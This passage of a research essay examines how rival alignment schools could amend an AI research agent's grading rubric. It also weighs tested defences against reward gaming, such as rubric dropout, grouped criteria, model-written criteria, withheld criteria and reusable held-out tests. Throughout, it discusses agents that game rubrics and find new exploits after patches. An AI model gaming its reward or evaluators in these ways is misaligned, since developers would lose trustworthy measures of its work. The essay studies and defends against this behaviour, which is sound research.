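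Alignment schools could have an editor remove the findings from the agent's papers before anyone writes an amendment. The people writing it would see each paper's question, method and marks from the grader, but not what the agent found. This suits the crux criteria well, since whether an experiment is a fair test of deceptive abilities shouldn't depend on its result.

But hiding individual results doesn't hide general patterns. Members of both schools know that the quizzes nearly always show an increase, so they could work out, without seeing any results, that excluding the quizzes will mostly remove papers that seem to support the takeover-avoidance school.

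### A conference that changed its rules

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, recently changed its criteria because of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important open problems. The committee worried that authors might not understand their own papers well enough to answer basic questions about the results. It also expected a flood of submissions.

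Each author can submit at most five papers to STOC 2027. Papers carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly. Authors, committee members and reviewers can all use language models. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains it, and the committee treats a paper without one as withdrawn. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should be 20 to 30 minutes long and provide evidence that the authors understand the work.

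Several of the STOC committee's practices would suit an amendment to a rubric. Its 99 members debated the changes and voted on them, and a separate steering committee approved them. The committee described the policies as experiments that later conferences could revise. STOC announced the main changes in its call for papers, before the deadline, so they applied to future submissions and did not reopen old decisions. It also allowed authors to request exceptions.

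It is too early to say how well the rules work, because authors won't hear the committee's decisions until February 2027. Even with the limit of five papers, the public list from STOC has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The committee had guessed 1,200 to 1,600, and possibly many more without new policies. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit.

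The video requirement also shows how a repair can make the hard case possible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A reviewer who dislikes a result could therefore blame the talk. The committee may be willing to accept that risk because its members, unlike rival alignment schools, broadly agree on what good work in their field looks like.

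Conferences can also impose changes on authors. The machine-learning conference ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, or one for those who have never published at a major conference in the field. FOCS, a theory conference, is asking its community first. The *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio is open until January 2027, but its organisers stress that it isn't binding. A school in a shared agreement would want more than a survey, since it must be able to refuse a change.

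Organisations can also tighten their criteria without admitting to any change. After a flood of AI-generated computer science reviews and position papers, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, became stricter about accepting them but noted that this was technically not a new rule. The Decoder reports that such papers had never been an official category, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. A school could similarly claim that a quiz never counted as a test under criterion 9 and that the grader should stop accepting quizzes. Even if that is true, a new reading of a criterion can change the scores as much as new wording can. The schools should therefore treat changes to the grader or its instructions as amendments too.

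### A possible amendment procedure

The following procedure is a reconstruction, put together from the practices above. Nobody appears to have tried the whole of it.

1. Before training starts, the schools agree on what evidence will open talks about an amendment.
2. Whoever alleges gaming has to demonstrate it, using a kind of test that both schools accepted in advance.
3. People who haven't seen the results write the change.
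4. Both schools and a neutral party approve it.
5. The change applies only to future training.
6. The developer reports past results under both the old and the new versions.

A panel of better graders who don't affect the reward could provide the evidence for opening talks. For instance, talks might begin if the panel rejects more than 30% of the credit the agent has newly earned. A school couldn't trigger them just because it disliked one paper. The threshold needs care because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the developer runs 18 checks during training, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 60% chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the chance of opening talks by mistake to about 4%.

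A panel applying the same criteria could miss a gap in them, and the schools won't foresee every kind of gaming. Each school could therefore also have two challenges per training run, and lose one whenever it fails to demonstrate gaming. A school that dislikes a result could still use a challenge to start talks, but it would then have to produce evidence of gaming.

The demonstration matters most in the hard case. For criterion 9, the developer could train two control models, one to be better at deceiving an overseer and the other to know more facts without becoming better at deception. A good test should show an increase in deceptive ability only for the first. The quiz would probably show an increase for both, which would mean it doesn't distinguish deceptive ability from general knowledge. If the agent's deception test distinguished the two models, the takeover-avoidance school would struggle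 to dismiss it as worthless.

The school might still object that a model trained to deceive is a poor substitute for one that picks up deception as a side effect. That could be a serious scientific point or an excuse, and nobody can reliably tell which once the result is known. So the schools should choose the control models before the agent produces anything. They can't prepare a control model for every dispute, and they may not be able to prepare any for questions about systems far more capable than today's.

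The change should be written by people who don't know the results, which helps with both the hard case and deadlock. They can't target a particular finding, and each school has less reason to suspect the other's drafters. If the general pattern is obvious, as it is with the quizzes, the main protection has to come from the control models.

Deadlock is most likely at the approval stage. Suppose each of the three parties would independently accept a sound amendment 80% of the time. The amendment would pass about 51% of the time under a unanimity rule and about 90% under a two-thirds rule. But a two-thirds rule would let one school and the neutral party overrule the other school, and each school joined the agreement to avoid being overruled. The schools could require unanimity for lasting changes and let any two parties suspend a criterion for a short time.

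If the schools suspended criterion 9 alone, the social-judiciousness school might not mind if the talks dragged on. It would be fairer to suspend criteria 9 and 10 together, so that each school temporarily loses the one it cares about. The agent would then train only on form and procedure, which nobody wants for long. After perhaps two weeks, training would stop until the schools agreed. A school that wanted to stop the research altogether could still do so by refusing to agree, and no default seems to remove that problem entirely.

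The neutral party could also break a deadlock over wording. Each school would submit one final proposal, and the neutral party would choose one but could not combine them. This would give each school an incentive to propose something reasonable. However, both schools would need to trust the neutral party, and such a person may be hard to find in a small field.

Applying amendments only to future training protects earlier promises. If the agent's deception test found no increase under the old wording, the takeover-avoidance school would still have to drop its objection. That would be unfair if the test was worthless, so the original promise should depend on the test working on the control models. A new reward also won't immediately remove a trick the agent has already learned, so it may be better for the developer to restart from a version saved before the gaming began. Restarting wouldn't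 change the scores of the agent's earlier papers.

One of the studies that Claesen and colleagues checked shows how reporting under both versions can work. Its researchers disclosed that they had excluded four participants for a reason that wasn't in their plan, and reported that including those four didn't change any of the results. With a rubric, the difference could be much larger. Suppose that 50 of the agent's papers used a quiz and 45 of those reported an increase in deceptive ability, while another 50 used a deception test and 10 of those reported an increase. Of the papers that meet criterion 9, 55% report an increase under the old wording and 20% under wording that excludes quizzes.

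Readers could compare the two figures to see how much the amendment mattered, but not whether it was a fair repair or an attempt to get rid of unwelcome papers, because either would shift the balance. To judge that, they would also need to see how the quiz performed on the control models. Each school would probably still quote the figure that suited it, but the developer could publish both without waiting for the schools to agree on which was better.

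Slow amendments may be a bigger obstacle than bad faith. When Anthropic's researchers patched their environment, the agents found new ways to game it. If the schools take weeks to agree on each amendment and the agents find a new trick within days, the schools will always be behind. Some training methods revise rubrics automatically during training, but rival schools would then have no chance to approve each change. For problems they can foresee, the schools could agree on the repair in advance. They could agree, for example, that a criterion loses half its weight once the panel rejects a certain share of the credits awarded under it. That would be a rule in Kydland and Prescott's sense, since nobody would have to decide anything after seeing the results.

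The procedure can't settle a dispute about what good research is. If one school thinks the agent's long ablation tables are padding and the other thinks they are thorough, no control model can show who is right, and an honest disagreement will look like the hard case to both schools. The schools could then keep the criterion as it is, or the agreement could let either school leave on a fixed date and train an agent on its own rubric. All scores up to that date would stand.

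## Which protections against gaming have been tested, and how well do they work?

Amendments are slow and can reopen the whole argument, so the schools would want as few as possible. Several groups have tested ways to make a rubric harder to game from the start. With the best methods, quality declined less or later, but no study has shown that a method prevents the decline altogether. The experiments covered medical advice, science questions, general chat and literature reports, and none used rubrics negotiated by rivals. Whether two schools could commit to each method in advance is therefore a matter of judgement.

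Stronger graders and the self-internalization gap can't make up for what the rubric leaves out, so most of the methods below change the criteria or how they count toward the score.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Protections that are completed before the agent starts fit an advance agreement most easily. One is the attack-and-repair procedure from Yang and colleagues, which made rubrics better at picking the better of two answers. The full method, in which the attacker writes an answer containing the defects, raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. A school that thinks a criterion is too loose should therefore write a worthless paper that would pass it, rather than argue about whether one could exist.

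The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, which on one benchmark went from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66. The evidence about gaming is indirect, because Yang and colleagues didn't track whether models trained on the repaired rubrics eventually learned to exploit them. Those models led on every comparison that corrected for length or formatting, so padding probably doesn't explain their better results.

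A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to everything good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes at the top of the scale do most of the damage. In the ideal case, training changes the chance that a model writes an answer $y$ like this:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the rubric score, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. After training, about 40% of the model's answers score above 0.9, up from 10%, and only 8% score below 0.5, down from 50%. Errors in how the rubric ranks the best answers therefore misdirect training much more than errors in how it ranks the bad ones.

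Their remedy starts with a pool of answers from strong models. The system scores the pool, takes the two highest-scoring answers, and has GPT-4.1 write criteria that tell them apart. It then repeats these steps with the new criteria. In one medical case, two good answers tied until the system added a criterion requiring answers to recommend urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

On pairs of good answers, the original rubrics agreed with the judge 40.3% of the time, counting ties as mistakes. Refining them with four pairs of answers raised agreement to 48% to 49%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the refined medical rubrics beat a reference model in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged these comparisons, which may make the method look better than it is. But the model's score on HealthBench also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. In longer runs, refinement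 delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

Two schools could do the same thing by hand with published papers. In the example rubric, a polished paper with neither crux test ties at 0.8 with a rougher paper that has both, so the schools would have to say which is better and write down why. However, Zhang and colleagues had one judge to decide which answer was better, whereas the two schools may prefer different papers. The comparison would then produce two rival criteria and no agreement, but it would at least show the schools what they disagree about before they sign anything.

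### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributed part of the decline in the quality of medical answers to adding up points. Its full remedy, ProRubric, is also applied before training. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a single description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which states when the group earns no points regardless of what else the answer contains. In medicine, one such condition is delaying urgent care.

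Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model meets criterion $i$. If the criteria are independent, the reward for improving on one of them depends on the others in its group $g$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

$W_g$ is the group's weight and $W$ is the total weight. If the group has three other criteria and the model meets each half the time, improving on the fourth is worth only an eighth of the group's share. Once the model nearly always meets the other three, improving on the fourth is worth almost the whole share. So the model gains more by completing one piece of work than by starting several.

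The researchers scored each version on the physicians' separate criteria, which never affected the reward:

| How the reward combined the criteria | Physicians' score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Added up one by one | 26.0 |
| Grouped, with the original wording | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten, without failure clauses | 34.5 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 |
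| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

The trained models' scores are averages over three runs. The improvement over adding up points is convincing and appeared again in a larger model. The extra two points from failure clauses are within the variation between runs. All the trained models still did much worse than the untrained one, partly because points still add up across groups. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting them matters more there.

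In the last row of the table, giving the grader the whole list worked as well as ProRubric, but it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the grader. Grouping gets about the same benefit and keeps those trade-offs in the written agreement. The schools could also deal with the quizzes about deception by adding a failure clause, so that criterion 9 earns nothing if a model that merely knew more facts would also score higher on the test. But the grader would then give one verdict for the whole group, so each of its mistakes would affect more of the score.

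### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out a share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time. The method scores all 16 attempts at a question on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

The researchers trained models with a cheap grader and, every 20 steps, used a grader that cost 20 times as much to check the models' answers on benchmarks outside the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the score from the more expensive grader peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Dropout, which left out about half the criteria, reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Over the last 200 steps, the average score was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without it. In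 medicine, the gain from dropout was only 2 points, and leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would therefore gain little from dropout, which mainly protects against the effects of training for too long.

The mathematics explains what dropout can and can't do. Let $\delta_k$ be how far an attempt's mark on criterion $k$ exceeds the average for its group of attempts. Its overall lead is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$, before the training algorithm rescales it. If the program leaves out each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead becomes random, with

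$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Dropout shrinks every lead by the same proportion on average, so it doesn't change what training favours. It does add noise, mostly to attempts whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and every weight is 1. If one attempt leads by 0.8 on one criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of eight criteria, each attempt's total lead averages 0.4 after dropout. The standard deviation is 0.40 for the first attempt and 0.14 for the second.

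Dropout could in theory slow the learning of honest crux experiments as well as tricks, because a crux experiment that few other attempts include produces a single large lead, just as a trick aimed at one criterion does. But by the end of the science runs, the model trained with dropout met 55.9% of the criteria about making comparisons, against 41.9% for ordinary training, and 64.8% of those about limitations, against 52.4%. The researchers treat their explanation for the benefit as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

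Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped half the time, all three are dropped together in only 12.5% of cases. When the researchers grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a block, results improved in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which attempts differed most, did worse than ordinary training.

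Dropout suits an advance agreement well because the schools would still agree on every criterion and weight, adding only the dropout rate and a rule for making the random choices. In the experiment, the program derived each choice from the question's identifier and the step number, so anyone with the logs could repeat the calculation and check that the developer hadn't left out criterion 9 more often than criterion 10. The schools might dislike that if the program kept five of the ten criteria at random, neither crux criterion would count in 22% of cases. They could exempt both from dropout, but then the agent would always be scored on those two, and dropout wouldn't protect them from gaming.

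### Does it help to keep the agent guessing?

The idea that uncertainty discourages gaming is much older than AI. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would have to study everything if they couldn't predict what the examination would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when uncertainty discourages gaming.

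In one model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants effort on both. If pay is a fixed sum for each unit of performance and the worker knows the rates, some workers will neglect the task they find harder. The employer can instead commit to choosing randomly between two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, so the worker must divide effort between the tasks without knowing which scheme will apply.

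Suppose one scheme pays 3 for each hour on task A and 1 for each hour on task B, and the other reverses the rates. A worker who spends all ten hours on task A earns 30 or 10, each with a 50% chance. A worker who divides the time equally always earns 20. Both choices average 20, so only a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide the time.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better than a random one if the worker is not risk-averse enough, if the worker has no private information about the tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance between the tasks enough. Risk-averse workers also want higher pay to accept a random scheme.

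Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so an agent in training has no comparable aversion to risk. Choosing randomly between two sets of weights gives it the same average reward as using their midpoint, as the dropout formula also implies. The economic argument therefore gives little support for hiding the weights. Dropout may still help through a different mechanism, by adding noise to learning. An agent that reads the rubric and plans its work cautiously might behave more like Bentham's candidates, but nobody appears to have tested this.

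### Letting a model write new criteria

None of these protections can penalise a fault the schools forgot to list. Two projects use a language model to write new criteria during training, after it has seen what the agent is doing.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with criteria written by people. At each step, another model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria, and a further pass removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria for each question. Some are general protections against gaming, such as a criterion against listing too many things.

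The model trained with human-written criteria alone won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, while the model trained with the extra criteria won up to 55.0%. On a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length, the same two models won 28.0% and 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the improvement. Accuracy on difficult science questions with fixed answers rose from 36.2% to 38.1% with the extra criteria. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure gaming directly.

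They also prove that omitting criteria from a rubric causes an error in the training update that is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. This supports adding the missing criteria, assuming they belong in the rubric. A bad criterion written by a model could make the error larger.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to an agent that searches the literature and writes reports with citations, which is closer to a research agent. A model writes some permanent criteria for each question after searching the web. During training, it adds criteria that reward newly discovered strengths or penalise bad habits. For example, a new criterion can penalise an agent for copying its sources word for word to make its citations look accurate. To keep the list short, the program deletes added criteria on which all attempts score the same, then keeps those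 with the widest spread of scores.

The added criteria raised the average score by up to 2 points over the permanent criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always lead to better benchmark results.

Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most could be a problem for alignment schools, because the program would delete a difficult crux criterion before a moderately easy one unless the schools made the difficult one permanent. If 10% of attempts pass a criterion, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.5 if half of them pass. The rule also resembles the reweighting that did worse than ordinary training in the dropout experiments, although those experiments didn't involve writing new criteria.

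If the schools used either method, a model would add criteria that neither school had approved to their agreed starting list. Eight additions of equal weight would reduce each crux criterion in the example rubric from 10% of the total to 5.6%. The additions could also favour one school without anyone noticing. A new criterion such as "avoids speculation about future systems" sounds like good practice, but it would penalise much of what the takeover-avoidance school does.

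The schools could limit the damage by making all the negotiated criteria permanent, capping the weight of criteria added later at perhaps 20%, and allowing only additions that penalise faults. Shao and colleagues used permanent criteria, but neither project tested a cap or involved two sides that disagreed about what counts as a fault.

The evidence on using one general standard for every task is also discouraging. When a grader used the same general instructions for all questions, 500 steps of training moved the agent's average score only from 54.7 to 54.8. The agent improved on one benchmark and got worse on three. Training with criteria written for each question after a search gave an average of 56.7. The general standard was a simple prompt, so a carefully negotiated list might do better, but the schools may still need to add criteria for particular topics.

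### Criteria that never affect the reward

An agent can learn to meet a criterion that affects the reward even if the criterion is secret. Criteria that never affect the reward are much harder to game, which is why *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could detect the decline using physicians' criteria.

Two schools could agree on some criteria privately and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. When they revealed the criteria after training, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the text hadn't changed. This would commit the schools to the criteria in advance without telling the agent what the test contains. The schools would also have to keep the criteria out of the agent's training data and away from anyone who adjusts its reward.

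Judges can also compare papers without a rubric, which might reveal problems that neither list covers. When two judges compared the untrained medical model with the one trained by adding up points, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In a related test, a judge from the same model family as the training grader also found a decline on the physicians' criteria, but a smaller one. The schools should therefore use several judges, none closely related to the grader.

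But a judge without a rubric can favor one school's idea of good research, and using its preferences as the reward would bring back the problem the schools wrote the rubric to avoid. It would be safer to use these judges only to detect gaming. For instance, the schools could agree to pause training if judges chosen by each of them prefer papers from an earlier version of the agent.

### Reusing a test without wearing it out

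A held-out test loses its value if the developer keeps consulting it, because even without training on its scores, the developer may keep changing the agent until it does well on those particular questions. With the weak-to-strong agents, only a very tight cap on submissions prevented similar gaming. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to get more use out of a test by revealing less each time.

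Their procedure, Thresholdout, compares the average score on practice data with the average on held-out data:

1. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close.
2. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added.

Suppose an agent scores 0.78 on practice research questions and 0.76 on the held-out ones, and the tolerance is about 0.05. The developer learns only that the two scores are within the tolerance. If the held-out score were 0.60, the developer would see a number near 0.60, and this would use up part of a limited budget.

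For a test with $n$ questions drawn independently from the same source, the number of checks can grow exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the two scores disagree grows no faster than $n^2$. Dwork and colleagues illustrated the method with synthetic data.

They also give a simpler argument for limiting how much the answers reveal. If all the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. If an analysis chosen in advance would mislead with probability $\beta$, one chosen after seeing those answers would mislead with probability at most $2^k\beta$. With $\beta$ at one in a billion, ten yes-or-no answers raise this limit to about one in a million. After 30 answers the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

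The guarantee lasts much longer if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose the developer can make 1,000 checks but must stop using the test after the second failure. There are then at most 500,501 possible histories of passes and failures, and the limit is about 0.05%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a second procedure, SparseValidate. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt developed a related method for competition leaderboards. Leaderboards face a problem similar to agents resubmitting the same essay until they get lucky.

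The schools could easily commit to the questions, the tolerance and the number of failures in advance. But the guarantee covers only cases where a score on the test questions doesn't carry over to new questions of the same kind. If the grader accepts quizzes as deception tests, it will do so on both practice and held-out questions, and the two scores will agree.

### Committing to a procedure

The schools can agree in advance on a procedure for choosing or changing criteria, rather than fixing every criterion for every step, as long as nobody can adjust the procedure after seeing the results. This still counts as precommitment, but how much it protects the schools depends on how well they can predict what the procedure will do.

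With dropout, the schools can predict almost everything, since they have approved every criterion and know how often each will count. The experiments moderately support dropout as a way to slow gaming. If a model wrote the criteria, the schools would know its instructions but not the criteria it would write. Existing studies suggest that such criteria can improve answers, but they don't show that the criteria would be fair to both schools. Before signing, the schools could run the procedure on old papers from each side and check whether the new criteria consistently lowered one side's scores.

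Combining several methods seems sensible, because they address different failures, but these studies don't show how well the combinations would work.

| Method | Mainly addresses | Evidence | Can the schools precommit to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair | Rubric gap | Moderate for rubric quality, indirect for gaming | Yes, if they agree on what counts as a defect |
| Separating excellent from good work | Rubric gap | Moderate; delays the decline | Yes, if they agree on which work is better |
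| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Rubric gap | Fairly strong in medicine for grouping, weak for the clauses | Yes |
| Random omission of criteria | Grader error | Moderate; slows the decline | Yes, including the random choices |
| Unpredictable weights | Rubric gap, in theory | Proof for risk-averse people, little support for agents in training | Yes |
| New criteria from a model | Rubric gap | Moderate for quality, weak for gaming | Only to the procedure, not the criteria |
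| Withheld criteria and judges without a rubric | Detecting grader error and rubric gaps | Fairly strong for detection, but judges can disagree | Yes |
| Reusable held-out test | Overuse of a test | Strong proof, not tested on research agents | Yes |
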